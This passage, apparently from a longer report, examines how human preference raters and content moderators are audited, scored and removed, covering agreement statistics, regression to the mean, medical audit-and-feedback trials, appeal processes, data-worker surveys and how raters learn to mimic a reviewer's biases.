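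In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. If they were all equally accurate and erred independently, the formula implies that each was right about 84% of the time, so a flawless rater would have matched any one of them on about 84% of items.

The assumption that errors are independent is the least realistic part of this calculation. If the rater and the reviewer both favor long answers, they will make many of the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counts as a match. With accuracies of 85% and 90%, they would agree on 75% of items if they never erred on the same one, and on 95% if the rater also made every mistake the reviewer made. A rater could gain up to 20 points this way without becoming more accurate. Without shared mistakes, a rater can't expect to score above the reviewer's accuracy, so one who stays above that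 level for long has probably picked up some of the reviewer's errors.

If an item has no right answer, *a* and *r* have no meaning, and the score measures only how often two people prefer the same thing.

### How much of a score is chance

Fifty items are a small sample even when the reviewer is perfect. If a rater matches the reviewer on a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen items, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

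1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

A rater's score of 88% on 50 items has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so her long-run agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 97%. Halving the margin to 4.5 points would take four times as many audits, and reducing it to 3 points would take about 450. At five minutes each, 450 audits would take a reviewer more than 37 hours for one rater.

Comparing two raters is harder still, because both scores contain error. If one rater scores 88% and a colleague scores 80%, each on 50 items, the 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points.

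Rankings make it easy to overlook how much audit scores vary by chance. Suppose twenty raters would each agree with the reviewer 88% of the time in the long run. If the reviewer audits 50 items from each, the best score will be around 96% and the worst around 79%. The ranking will appear to show a strong rater and a weak one, although all twenty are equally good. A manager who removes people based on one such ranking will sometimes remove a good rater who was unlucky.

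### Why raters improve after a warning

Suppose a manager has 100 of these equally good raters and warns everyone who scores 80% or less in a given week. About seven raters will receive a warning, and their average score that week will be between 78% and 79%. The next week they can expect to average 88% again, so they will appear to have gained more than nine points even if none of them read the warning.

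This is regression to the mean. An unusually bad score is partly bad luck, which usually doesn't repeat. Unusually good scores fall for the same reason. If the manager praises the five or so raters who scored 96% or more, their average will drop by more than eight points the following week. He could easily conclude that warnings work and praise makes people careless.

Real raters do differ from one another, so only part of an unusual score is luck. If *k* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between raters, then a rough forecast for the next period is

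expected score = team average + k × (current score − team average)

If half the variation in raters' scores reflects lasting differences between them, a rater who scores 78% in a team averaging 88% can expect to score 83% next time, even without a warning. If her manager does warn her, the first five points of her recovery are therefore not evidence that the warning worked. To find out whether it had an effect, the manager would have to compare her with similar raters who received no warning.

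Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed people scoring essays from a California school examination through five periods. The researchers gave table leaders feedback on raters' severity, meaning how low a rater's scores are for essays of the same quality, and the leaders interpreted it and passed it on. Over time the raters drifted toward the average, but the planned comparison between raters with and without feedback did not succeed, so the drift may have had nothing to do with the feedback.

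### Scorecards in medicine

Doctors have received summaries of their audited work for much longer than preference raters have. *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) describes an example from 1956, in which the epidemiologist Paul Lembcke compared surgeons in one hospital on major pelvic operations. After the surgeons saw the data, they performed fewer operations of the kind he had judged unjustified.

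Researchers have since run hundreds of randomized trials. The doctors with the worst records regress to the mean in the control group too, so regression cannot explain a difference between the groups. Cochrane, an international organization that synthesizes medical research, pools the evidence up to June 2020 in *Audit and feedback* (2026), a review whose lead author is Ivers. It covers 292 trials, and physicians received the feedback in four-fifths of them. Most of the trials concerned prescribing or ordering tests.

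Audit and feedback typically has a modest effect. Cochrane looked at 558 yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a doctor prescribed the recommended drug, in 177 trials that compared audit and feedback with a control. The median gain was 2.7 percentage points, with an interquartile range of 0.0 to 8.6, so feedback brought no gain or made things worse in about a quarter of the outcomes. The mean gain was 6.2 points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2). The mean gives more weight to larger trials, and a minority of large gains probably also pulls it above the median. If doctors without feedback follow a guideline for 70 patients in 100, those with feedback might follow it for 73 to 76.

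Even these gains can't be attributed to scorecards alone, because more than half of the groups in the trials also received some form of education, and 15% received reminders. Cochrane rated 39% of the trials as having a high risk of bias and had moderate confidence in the average effect.

Feedback helped more when doctors started from a lower level. Cochrane also compared trials with and without particular features, and found larger effects in trials with the features in the left-hand column below. The right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent for preference raters.

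| Feature that went with larger effects | Equivalent on a preference project |
|---|---|
| Data on the individual, not the team | A separate score for each rater |
| Comparison with top peers or a benchmark | A target, or the scores of the best raters |
| A local champion whom the recipient knows | A reviewer or team lead who has worked with the rater |
| Interactive delivery, not just written or lecture-style | A conversation about the scorecard |
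| Help in engaging with the results | Paid time to go through the audited items |
| An action plan with specific advice | "Check each factual claim before you choose" |

Neither the number of measures in the audit nor comparison with the average of all peers made a significant difference. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which surprised the reviewers. Repetition is usually expected to help because, as Ivers and Foy explain, a busy doctor can ignore one report but will find it harder to ignore a series that keeps showing the same gap, especially if colleagues are improving.

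Most of these findings come from comparing one trial with another, so they don't establish that a feature of the feedback caused the difference in results. Researchers may send repeated reports mainly when a habit is hard to change. People may also stop reading a report that arrives every month. Cochrane has firmer evidence on two points, from trials that compared designs directly. The results favor comparing people with their peers and making the most important problems easy to find and act on.

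A preference scorecard with only a percentage and a rank lacks most of the features in the table. A project could add several of them with little effort. For example, a reviewer could write three sentences of specific advice under the score in a few minutes, which would give the rater something to do differently.

### Compliance with a known standard

It is harder to say whether the effect would be as large for preference raters as it was in medicine. The trials measured whether professionals did more of what researchers had already identified as good practice. Ivers and Foy say the method assumes that people can measure the relevant parts of quality accurately and quickly, and that professionals who learn of a gap in their performance will try to close it. They distinguish research, which finds out what the right thing to do is, from audit, which checks that people do it.

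Lembcke's principles for choosing audit criteria included objectivity and verifiability. Whether a doctor ordered a blood test meets both, because an auditor can read it from the records and a second auditor will find the same thing. Much of a preference audit would meet neither. A reviewer who marks "A is better" as wrong because he finds A cold is deciding what good practice is while he measures it.

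Parts of a preference rater's job resemble the tasks in the medical trials. Labeling instructions may require raters to check factual claims, reject a response that ignores a word limit, or write a reason for every choice. A project could score each of these separately, and the Cochrane results would be a reasonable guide to what feedback might achieve. For judgments of tone or helpfulness, those results show at most that a scorecard can change behavior.

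Scoring only what someone can verify is also risky. Ivers and Foy warn of tunnel vision, in which professionals focus on what the audit measures and neglect more important care, and of gaming, in which they manipulate data to appear to meet a target. A rater scored on word limits and written reasons may read the responses less closely.

The incentives also differ. Ivers and Foy write that audit and feedback relies more on professionals' own wish to improve than on explicit rewards or penalties. Preference raters, however, often face removal if their scores fall below a threshold. A doctor who dislikes a report can put it aside, but a rater may have to raise her score by whatever means she can find.

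### When feedback lowers performance

Feedback in medicine has a modest average benefit but sometimes fails, and feedback in general also sometimes fails. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 effects from studies with 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to put a typical person who receives feedback ahead of about 66% of those who don't. But more than a third of the interventions lowered performance.

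Kluger and DeNisi could not explain the failures by chance, or by whether the feedback was positive or negative. They proposed that the effect depends on where the feedback directs a person's attention, and described three levels. At the lowest level, people think about the details of the task and how to do it. At the middle level, they think about how hard to work at it. At the highest level, they think about themselves, including what the result means for their self-image or other goals. The evidence suggested that feedback works less well as attention moves from the task toward the self.

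A rater who has missed several factual errors might receive any of three messages. "In four of your six mismatches, the response you chose contained a false date" directs her attention to dates. "You are three points below target" encourages her to try harder, but doesn't show her what to work on. "You are ranked 37th of 40" will probably make her think about whether she is any good at the job and how long she will keep it, which takes her attention away from the responses.

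The theory is plausible but preliminary. Kluger and DeNisi acknowledged that features of the task also change the effect, in ways researchers did not understand well. Their studies also needed some measure of performance, and for a preference rater with one reviewer, the only measure may be how often she agrees with that reviewer. Worry about her rank could raise her agreement score while drawing her attention away from the responses and toward the reviewer's taste.

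### Comparison with other raters

Trials in medicine support comparing professionals with their peers, but Kluger and DeNisi later suggested that such comparisons may harm performance. Both can be right if the benefit comes from what people learn from the comparison. A doctor who sees that the best clinics give a recommended vaccine to 90% of eligible patients learns that 90% is achievable, and she already knows that she can reach it by giving more vaccines. A rater who sees that the best rater scored 96% learns neither that 96% is achievable nor how to reach it, and the score may be partly luck.

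Top-ranked preference raters may also be poor models for others to copy, since scores above the reviewer's own accuracy come from chance or from mistakes they share with the reviewer. Cochrane's advice to compare professionals with top performers assumes that the top performers do the best work. On a preference project, an independent panel would first need to check this.

Another kind of report shows each person how their ratings compare with everyone else's, without involving a reviewer. Hartwell and Campion, in *Getting on the Same Page* (2016), studied this in a large organization whose full-time interviewers scored job applicants on a seven-point scale. The data cover more than 20,000 interviews by 118 interviewers over four and a half years. Once a year, managers emailed each interviewer a spreadsheet showing the overall average rating and every interviewer's own average, identified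 only by code number. No bonus or penalty depended on these figures, but the interviewers knew their managers saw them.

After the first report, lenient interviewers became stricter and strict ones more lenient. The lenient ones changed more, as Hartwell and Campion had predicted, reasoning that interviewers feel more responsible for making a bad hire than for rejecting a good applicant. Agreement between interviewers rose, and each interviewer used a wider range of scores. Later reports had more mixed results. The researchers conclude that such feedback may lose its effect over time, which fits Cochrane's finding on repeated delivery. Changes in ratings followed the average over several years more closely than the average from the latest year.

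Every interviewer received the reports, so part of the movement toward the average may be regression to the mean. Turnover also complicates the result, since only 24 of the 62 interviewers who gave ratings before the first report were still giving them after the third.

The most important question for preference work is whether the interviewers got better at picking good employees. Hartwell and Campion could not obtain data on how the people hired went on to perform, so they simulated it. In the simulation, differences in leniency did not affect how well ratings predicted job performance, but they did affect which applicants got the job. Aligning interviewers with one another may therefore make hiring fairer to applicants who get a strict interviewer, without making the ratings better at predicting performance. Similarly, a preference project could get its raters to agree more and end up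 with labels that are different but no better.

The theory behind Hartwell and Campion's interview study gives another reason for caution. They draw on the psychologist Leon Festinger's argument that people compare themselves with others particularly when they have no objective standard. The interviewers had written anchors describing low, medium and high answers, and the researchers expected the reports to help mainly where an answer fell between anchors. Preference raters also lack a clear standard when the guide doesn't settle a question, so peer averages are likely to influence them most on the items where there is least reason to think the majority is right.

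### Individual bias reports

The closest parallel to a detailed scorecard for preference raters comes from language testing, where raters score essays and spoken answers against written criteria. Testing organizations can send each rater a report on their habits, such as scoring too harshly or being unusually strict about grammar. Like preference raters, language test raters judge open-ended language without an answer key, but they can usually compare their scores with those of experienced colleagues.

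Researchers often measure these habits with a many-facet Rasch model, which tries to separate the rater from the essay. In its usual form,

log( P(score k) / P(score k − 1) ) = essay quality − difficulty of the criterion − rater severity − threshold for k

A more severe rater is less likely to give an essay the higher of two neighboring scores. The model also measures misfit, which is how erratic a rater's scores are after accounting for severity. A rater who is always one point too harsh has low misfit, and an organization can correct her scores by adding a point. Misfit is high when a rater is harsh on some essays and generous on others of the same quality, and an organization can do little to correct those scores.

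Huang and Chen (2022), in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, ran a randomized experiment with 93 native Chinese speakers who had never rated before. A control group received no feedback, a second group received one individual report, and a third received two. Severity and leniency were less pronounced in both feedback groups than in the control group. Raters who received two reports were also less erratic than those who received one.

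The results on how long the improvement lasted are less consistent. People who had received two reports maintained the reduction in severity or leniency, while those who had received one maintained the reduction in misfit. If a second report reinforced the first, the group with two should have done at least as well on both measures. With about 30 people in each group, some of this pattern may be due to chance. The comparison with the control group is more reliable, and it makes this study the best available evidence that individual reports change how people rate.

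Other results in language testing are less consistent:

- Elder, Knoch and colleagues reported positive results in a 2005 paper titled *Individual feedback to enhance rater training: does it work?* In a 2007 study they found that raters varied considerably in how receptive they were to training.
- Volkov, Chang and colleagues (2017) tested an online system that lets raters compare their scores with experts' on a Canadian English test used in citizenship applications. They found it effective, but not uniformly stable.
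- *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency* compared 220 assessments of spoken English from before and after a training program. Raters became more consistent in how they ranked students, but the differences in severity between raters grew.

It is also often unclear which part of a program produced its effect. *Feedback on teachers' text assessment* points out that earlier courses for people scoring students' writing combined feedback on accuracy with discussions, videos and practice texts. None of them compared feedback alone with practice alone.

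A rater's severity matters on projects that collect a separate score for each response, but it does not affect which of two responses she prefers, because scoring every response a point too low leaves their order unchanged. The nearest equivalents in comparisons are tendencies to mark "much better" too readily, to avoid ties, or to favor whichever response is longer or comes first. Erratic judgment is as much a problem in comparisons as in scoring, because it changes which response the rater prefers.

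A bias report for a preference rater might show that she chose the longer response in 70% of her last 200 comparisons, while the project average was 58%. Unlike an agreement score, this would identify a specific habit, but it would not show that the habit is a fault. Her prompts may have come from people who wanted detail, or she may be right about length and the average rater too impatient.

She could also overcorrect. Her 70% has a margin of error of more than six points, so her usual rate might be 64%. If she lowers it by the full 12 points between 70% and the average, she will end up at 52%, six points below average. The next report will then give her a reason to raise her rate. If many raters overshot in this way, a project would see growing differences in severity, as in the study of spoken English, although nobody has shown that raters overshot there.

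Raters are likely to overshoot because the easiest way to change a percentage is to apply a blanket rule, such as choosing the shorter response when in doubt. A project could reduce the risk by printing the margin of error beside the figure and attaching a few comparisons in which an independent panel preferred the shorter response and the rater did not. She could then look for what she had missed in those responses rather than aim for 58%.

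## Thresholds for removing raters

A low audit score has no consequences for a rater until a manager sets a threshold and removes anyone who scores below it. Such a threshold can improve a project's labels, because raters may take more care and some of the weakest will leave. It can also remove surprisingly many good raters who had an unlucky week.

### From warning to removal

When a rater scores below the threshold, the manager usually gives a warning first. If the score stays low, the manager has the rater reread the guide, attend a training session or take a qualifying test. The manager then suspends the rater, which means no tasks and normally no pay, and finally removes them from the project. The rater may be able to appeal the verdict on a single item or the suspension.

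Companies often skip steps when they suspend or remove workers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes automated systems that flag workers who miss a target and may suspend them until they pass a new test. The vendor Mercor told Cox that it removes people as soon as it confirms that they used AI to complete a task.

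Some penalties are unrelated to label quality. Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues (2025), in *Who Powers AI?*, examined Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company that gives data annotation work to refugees and other people affected by conflict. Workers there received a strike if they offered to work and then withdrew, and three strikes meant no offers for six months. In April 2025 the company stopped giving strikes for withdrawals with a documented reason, such as illness, caring duties or an emergency. If a project removes people for several reasons at once, it can't attribute a later change in quality to its audit threshold alone.

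Retraining helps only if it covers the kind of item the rater gets wrong. A worker at the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company scores him every week on control tasks but trains him only for routine tasks.

### More effort or fewer weak raters

Suppose a project has 50 raters who are right 90% of the time and 50 who are right 70% of the time, so the average is 80%. If managers remove 25 of the weaker group, the average of the remaining 75 is

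(50 × 90% + 25 × 70%) / 75 = 83.3%

Removing raters who fail an audit can raise a project's average score even if nobody improves. For example, if the 75 raters who stay were already averaging 83.3%, the project's average could rise from 80% to 83.3% when the others leave. A manager who watches only that average would see the same rise if every rater had improved by 3.3 points. He can tell the difference by tracking the same raters over time, leaving out the audit that decided who stayed because some raters may have passed it by luck.

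The gain also depends on how accurate the replacements are. If the project hires 25 people who are right 80% of the time, its average accuracy will be 82.5%. If the new people start at 70% because they don't know the guide yet, the average will be back at 80%, and the project will have paid to recruit and train them.

A better label is equally useful to the reward model whether it comes from a rater who improved or from a stronger one who stayed, but the difference matters for planning because a project can remove its weak raters only once. Higher average agreement also doesn't guarantee a better model, since OpenAI's reward model did not improve when researchers left out workers with lower agreement.

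The threat of removal can also make raters try harder. The incentive is strongest for those near the threshold, because strong raters are already fairly safe and the weakest will probably fail whatever they do. In an audit of 20 items with a threshold of 80%, a rater who raises her long-run agreement with the reviewer from 80% to 85% cuts her chance of failing from 37% to 17%. Going from 90% to 95% cuts it from 4% to less than 1%, and going from 60% to 65% cuts it from 95% to 88%.

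Raters can prevent slips by trying harder, but not errors that come from missing knowledge. A rater who believes that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains will choose the wrong answer about cooking pasta there, even if her job depends on it, unless she thinks to look it up. Checking also takes time. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of workers had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Fear of removal may also lead raters to choose whichever label is easiest to defend.

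Field evidence rarely separates the two effects. In the experiment on drawing boxes around faces, for example, some of the rise in accuracy may have come from careless workers leaving.

Thresholds are most clearly useful against people who aren't doing the job at all. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately chose the worst. Someone who picks at random between two responses will match the reviewer about half the time and fail the 20-item audit more than 99% of the time. A much lower threshold of 60% would also work, because the random rater would fail each audit about 75% of the time, while a rater with a long-run agreement of 85% would fail about once in 800 audits.

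### How often a good rater fails

With a threshold of 80%, a rater needs at least 16 matches on 20 items. If her long-run agreement is 85%, she deserves to stay, but the chance that she gets 15 or fewer is

Σ C(20, m) × 0.85ᵐ × 0.15²⁰⁻ᵐ, summed from m = 0 to 15, ≈ 17%

Over six independent rounds, the chance that she falls below the threshold at least once is 1 − 0.83⁶, or about 67%. A project that removed people after one bad round would lose about two in three raters like her in that time. Larger audits reduce the problem slowly:

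| Audit in each round | Fails in one round | Fails at least once in six |
|---|---|---|
| 20 items | 17% | 67% |
| 50 items | 12% | 54% |
| 100 items | 7% | 34% |
| 200 items | 2% | 12% |
| 20 items, then 20 new ones if she fails | 3% | 16% |

A second audit (last row) protects raters like her with by far the least extra work. Most of them pass the first audit and don't need a second, so it adds only three or four items per rater per round on average. It also protects them better than an audit of 100 items, which takes five times as much work as the basic audit.

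The drawback is that weak raters also get a second chance. A rater whose long-run agreement is 70% fails a single audit 76% of the time but two in a row only 58%. Still, about 93% of such raters would be removed within three rounds.

The calculation so far uses 85% as her long-run score with this reviewer. If 85% is instead her accuracy, and the reviewer is right 90% of the time, her expected score falls to 78%. She then has a 46% chance of failing an audit of 20 items. With 100 items the chance rises to 63%, because her score on a larger audit is likely to be closer to 78%, which is below the threshold.

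Even with a second audit of 20 items by an equally fallible reviewer, she has a 21% chance of failing both audits in a given round and a 76% chance of doing so at least once in six rounds. To keep her, the project needs better reviewers, a lower threshold or a way to overturn wrong verdicts.

Repeated rounds also change who fails, so a threshold that works well at first can end up removing mainly raters the project should keep. Suppose the same 50 raters at 90% and 50 at 70% are now audited by a flawless reviewer, with 20 items per round and no second audit. In the first round, about 38 weak raters and two strong ones fail. If the project removes everyone who fails and hires nobody, only about two of each kind fail in the third round, and almost four in five of those who fail in the fourth are strong raters.

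### Facebook's 95% target

The most detailed account of a removal threshold in practice comes from content moderation. For *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, an article in The Verge, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona. One moderator, whom Newton calls Miguel, judged up to 400 posts a day, spending less than 30 seconds on each. He had to decide whether a post broke the rules and, if so, which rule. Correctly removing a post but giving the wrong reason counted as an error.

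Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week, of which Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 for audit. A quality assurance worker at Cognizant, who earned a dollar an hour more than he did, reviewed those decisions. Facebook's own employees then checked some of the worker's verdicts. The companies called the resulting figure "accuracy", but it measured agreement. "This number is fake," Miguel said, pointing out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision counted as correct.

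Facebook's target was 95%. Cognizant had never met it for a sustained period, and the site was at about 92% when the article appeared. Anyone below 95% risked losing their job. If the audit covered 50 posts, two errors gave 96% and three gave 94%. A moderator whose long-run agreement was exactly 95% would then miss the target in 46% of weeks, and one at the site's average of 92% would miss it in 77%.

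When a typical employee falls below the threshold most weeks, managers can't remove everyone who fails, so the score lets them justify removing almost anyone they choose. Cognizant offered coaching and a remedial program before firing people, but three former moderators told Newton that the program was often a pretext for pushing people out.

Moderators also had trouble finding out the right answer. Official policy changes usually came every other Wednesday, but guidance on developing issues came almost daily through an internal version of Facebook, which didn't always show posts in chronological order. Six current and former employees said they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of their feed. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, managers told moderators to remove a video and a few hours later told them to leave it up. When the rules didn't cover sexual images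 of choking, a team leader made up a test based on whether the fingers pressed into the skin. An auditor who followed a different version of the rules could mark a careful decision as an error.

Moderators could appeal each error, and they called a successful appeal "getting the point back". With 50 audited posts, one overturned verdict raised a score of 94% to 96%, above the target, so it made sense to appeal every time. Cognizant then made appeals harder by requiring a subject matter expert, another contractor, to approve them before the auditor saw them. Moderators who had lost too many points sometimes appealed to Facebook, which didn't always decide before Cognizant fired them.

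Cognizant prohibited moderators from lobbying auditors outside this process, but two former auditors said it happened regularly. One of them, whom Newton calls Randy, sometimes found moderators waiting at his car after work. Five or six times in a year, someone tried to intimidate him into changing a verdict, sometimes by threatening to beat him up. He started bringing a concealed gun to work. An auditor who reverses a verdict out of fear raises the moderator's score without any change in the moderation.

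A Cognizant executive said that the company would investigate and that bringing a gun to work violated its policy. A Facebook spokeswoman said the accounts did not reflect the daily experience of most contractors. During a visit that Facebook arranged, Newton spoke with five volunteers with their boss beside them, and they said they felt safe and supported. Neither group of interviewees was a random sample, so the article is better evidence of how the system worked than of how many people were treated badly.

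Preference raters are in a weaker position to appeal than moderators, who had a long rulebook to cite. A rater who disagrees with her reviewer about tone may have only her own judgment. Raters also often work from home, so confrontations in a parking lot are unlikely, but they can still argue by message.

### What appeals can correct

Suppose a reviewer who is right 90% of the time audits 1,000 two-way choices made by a rater who is right 85% of the time. They will disagree on about 220, and she will be right on 85 of those. If someone competent decided her appeals and overturned only the reviewer's 85 wrong verdicts, her score would rise from 78% to 86.5%. That is slightly above her accuracy because she and the reviewer both get about 15 of the same items wrong, and she has no reason to appeal those.

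Appeals work this well only if someone other than the original reviewer decides them, preferably without knowing which label is the rater's and which is the reviewer's. If the original reviewer decides, the raters who argue longest gain the most, and their scores partly measure persistence. Appeals also help the project evaluate its reviewers. If judges overturn many of one reviewer's verdicts and few of his colleagues', the reviewer is probably at fault rather than the raters.

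Managers may not want to spend time deciding appeals. A former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that someone without business expertise had marked down their response, although business was the worker's specialty. Managers often told workers who appealed to raise their average by doing more good work. That advice leaves the disputed mark in place and doesn't help workers who are already suspended.

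Humans in the Loop requires its subcontractors to give workers a clear way to appeal low ratings, corrections and non-payment. But Alyanak and colleagues found in 2024 that some subcontracted workers had no way to contact the company directly. The company has since promised to give all of them a contact address. The evidence from workers is 19 survey responses and six interviews, which is too little to show how well appeals work in practice.

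### What data workers say about metrics and suspension

The survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, conducted between April and July 2025, covered 160 data workers in the United States, 15 of whom also gave interviews. They worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their jobs included rating AI responses as well as judging search results, moderating content and writing.

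Only 14% of respondents said that the metrics they had to meet to stay in good standing were completely clear, while half called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. The results include no answer between "completely clear" and "somewhat unclear", so some who chose "somewhat unclear" may have had only minor doubts. Only 15% called their training highly effective, and 36% called it not effective. One GlobalLogic worker said that raters had to reach 97% accuracy with almost no training, using documents that didn't cover the variety of AI responses they saw. In an audit of 50 items, that threshold would allow only one mismatch.

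Thirty-one percent said that an employer had suspended them, and 88% of them received no pay during the suspension. A former Outlier worker described a three-month suspension for breaking community guidelines. Support sent what looked like an automatic reply, and the worker regained access only because a manager intervened. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged the account without good reason, though the platform never confirmed this.

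These percentages may not represent data workers in general. Both organizations behind the survey campaign for better conditions in these jobs. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, which would raise the figures, while people who had lost their jobs and left the networks may have been less likely to respond, which would lower them. The survey shows that a fair number of data workers are suspended without pay, but it didn't separate suspensions for low audit scores from those for other reasons, so it doesn't show how often a threshold is the cause.

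AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a preference rater in India who spent about three days comparing pairs of AI answers for Outlier and earned some $20 to $30. Before paying, Outlier suspended the rater's account and sent an email saying the rater had breached its policy. The rater asked why, received no proper response and was never paid. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions. The rater's testimony is not enough to establish whether the breach was real, and the rater learned nothing that would help on another project.

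### Suspected AI use and withheld reasons

Some companies withhold reasons on purpose. An internal document that Cox obtained tells people who review work for OpenAI, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI." It explains that people can hide AI use more easily if they know what reviewers look for. The document also prohibits AI detection tools as unreliable and tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue. Contractors said the signs include repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and finishing very quickly.

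One contractor called AI use "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed immediately. Another, who admitted to using AI, shared what they presented as a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

There is a good argument for keeping methods of detecting cheats secret. A rater who learns that reviewers look for dashes can delete them, and one who learns that reviewers check speed can wait before submitting, but neither change makes the label more genuine. Explaining a quality correction can improve labels, because the rater learns, for example, that an error on the user's main question outweighs extra detail. A company can therefore explain its standards for good work and still keep its detection methods secret without contradicting itself.

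The argument is weaker if reviewers often make mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use AI. Reviewers catch 80 of them but also wrongly suspect 45 of the 900 honest raters, or 5%. More than a third of the 125 accused raters are then innocent. These rates are illustrative, but even a small error rate can affect many people when most raters are honest.

An honest rater can hardly defend herself against an accusation based on an overall pattern in her work. She may write repetitively because she labels similar items all day, or finish quickly because her project has a strict time limit. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the platform's stated reason for not explaining suspensions is to stop scammers. She objected to punishing good people in order to punish bad ones.

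Secrecy also makes it harder for the company to notice its mistakes. Contractors post examples in Slack and ask each other whether they are AI-generated, and one contractor says the answer is usually yes. But people post work that already looks suspicious, and colleagues who look for the same signs will tend to agree. Unless the accused rater can respond with evidence, reviewers may never learn that they were wrong.

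A company could tell the rater which items it suspects without revealing the signs of cheating it looks for. She could then explain her choices in a call, show her notes or rate a few new items while someone watches. A second reviewer could judge the case without knowing the first reviewer's verdict. This would take longer than immediate removal, and a skilled cheat might still get through, but it would be worthwhile at least when a rater could lose several weeks' income.

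The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. When an automated system takes or supports such a decision, the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. It must also tell workers in advance the main factors its automated systems use and the weight given to each.

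Whether the duty to give reasons covers raters depends largely on what counts as automated support. The duty probably applies if software calculates an agreement score and flags everyone below 80%, provided that the vendor counts as a digital labor platform. It may not apply if a reviewer suspects a rater of using AI without relying on any software.

EU member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, reported the day before the deadline that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws. By the day after it, four of the 27 member states had done so, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*.

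## Predicting the reviewer instead of judging the responses

A rater who could lose her job over a low agreement score has good reason to ask which response the reviewer will choose, as well as which one is better. On most items, these are the same response. When they differ, she scores higher by matching the reviewer, even if the company calls the score "accuracy", as Facebook did with its moderators.

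### A label that is probably wrong but probably matches

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool sweater. Response A gives two correct steps, while Response B gives eight steps, one of which the rater suspects would shrink the wool. She is 70% sure A is better. But she knows from earlier corrections that her reviewer likes thorough answers, and she thinks there is a 65% chance he will choose B.

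| Her label | Chance that it is right | Chance that it matches the reviewer's |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 35% |
| B | 30% | 65% |

Reporting B nearly doubles her chance of matching the reviewer but more than halves her chance of being right. Choosing B might be sensible deference if his preference had made her doubt A, but her 70% confidence in A already allows for the possibility that he knows more about wool than she does.

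If one comparison in ten is like this and she switches her label on all of them, her expected agreement score rises by 3 points and her accuracy falls by 4. Switching benefits a rater who is close to a removal threshold. If her expected score was 78%, switching cuts her chance of failing the 20-item audit described earlier from 46% to 33%.

The conflict depends on what she knows about the reviewer. Suppose she knows only that he is right 80% of the time and that his mistakes have nothing to do with hers. The formula for expected agreement then gives a 62% chance that he will choose A, so A is the best label for both her accuracy and her score. The same is true whenever she thinks A is more likely to be better and the reviewer does better than chance. An honest label therefore gives her the best expected score until she learns how this reviewer errs on this kind of item. She learns that mainly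 from his corrections, so even feedback meant purely to teach her will gradually show her when an honest label is likely to lose her points.

### How a reviewer's bias enters the labels

The same thing happens when raters report how much better one response is. Let *t* be the true difference in quality, with positive numbers favoring B. The rater can't observe *t*, but she reads both responses and forms an impression *x*, which is *t* plus some error. The reviewer's rating is

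y = t + b + u

where *b* is a bias the rater knows about, such as extra credit for length, and *u* is random error that averages zero and has nothing to do with her impression. She submits a report *m*, and the project penalizes her by the squared distance between *m* and *y*. The report with the lowest expected penalty is her best prediction of *y*:

m = E[t | x] + b

The first term is her best estimate of the true difference, given her impression. The reviewer's random error drops out because she can't predict it. She can predict his bias, so she adds all of it to her label. Compared with an honest report, adding *b* lowers her expected penalty by *b*² and raises the expected squared error of the label by the same amount.

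If a rater thinks A is better by 1 point, but B is longer and the reviewer gives longer responses an extra 1.5 points, she will report that B is better by half a point. The reviewer's random errors don't change her label, however large they are. A consistent reviewer with a strong bias can therefore damage the data more than an erratic one without a bias, although the erratic one makes raters' scores less reliable.

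A new rater doesn't know *b* and has to infer it from corrections. If she starts with no idea which way the reviewer leans, the share of his bias in her labels after *n* corrections will average

n / (n + k)

where *k* is larger when each correction is a noisier sign of his bias. With *k* at 4, her labels include half the bias after four corrections and 80% after 16. In this model, more frequent feedback brings the reviewer's bias into the data sooner. Good corrections also make her own impression more accurate, so her labels can become better informed and more biased at the same time.

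If several reviewers share the auditing and a rater can't tell who will check an item, the *b* in her best report is the reviewers' average bias. Biases in opposite directions then cancel, and her best report is an honest one. They won't cancel if the reviewers all learned the same habits from one team lead. Similarly, averaging the labels of several raters won't remove a bias that those raters all learned from the same reviewer.

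### When predicting the reviewer is the job

A manager could reply that raters are supposed to predict the reviewer. If the guide ranks warmth above brevity, a rater who prefers brevity is expected to set her own taste aside, and a reviewer who applies the guide correctly shows her how. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers' judgment was the standard, so a rater who learned to predict it was doing her job.

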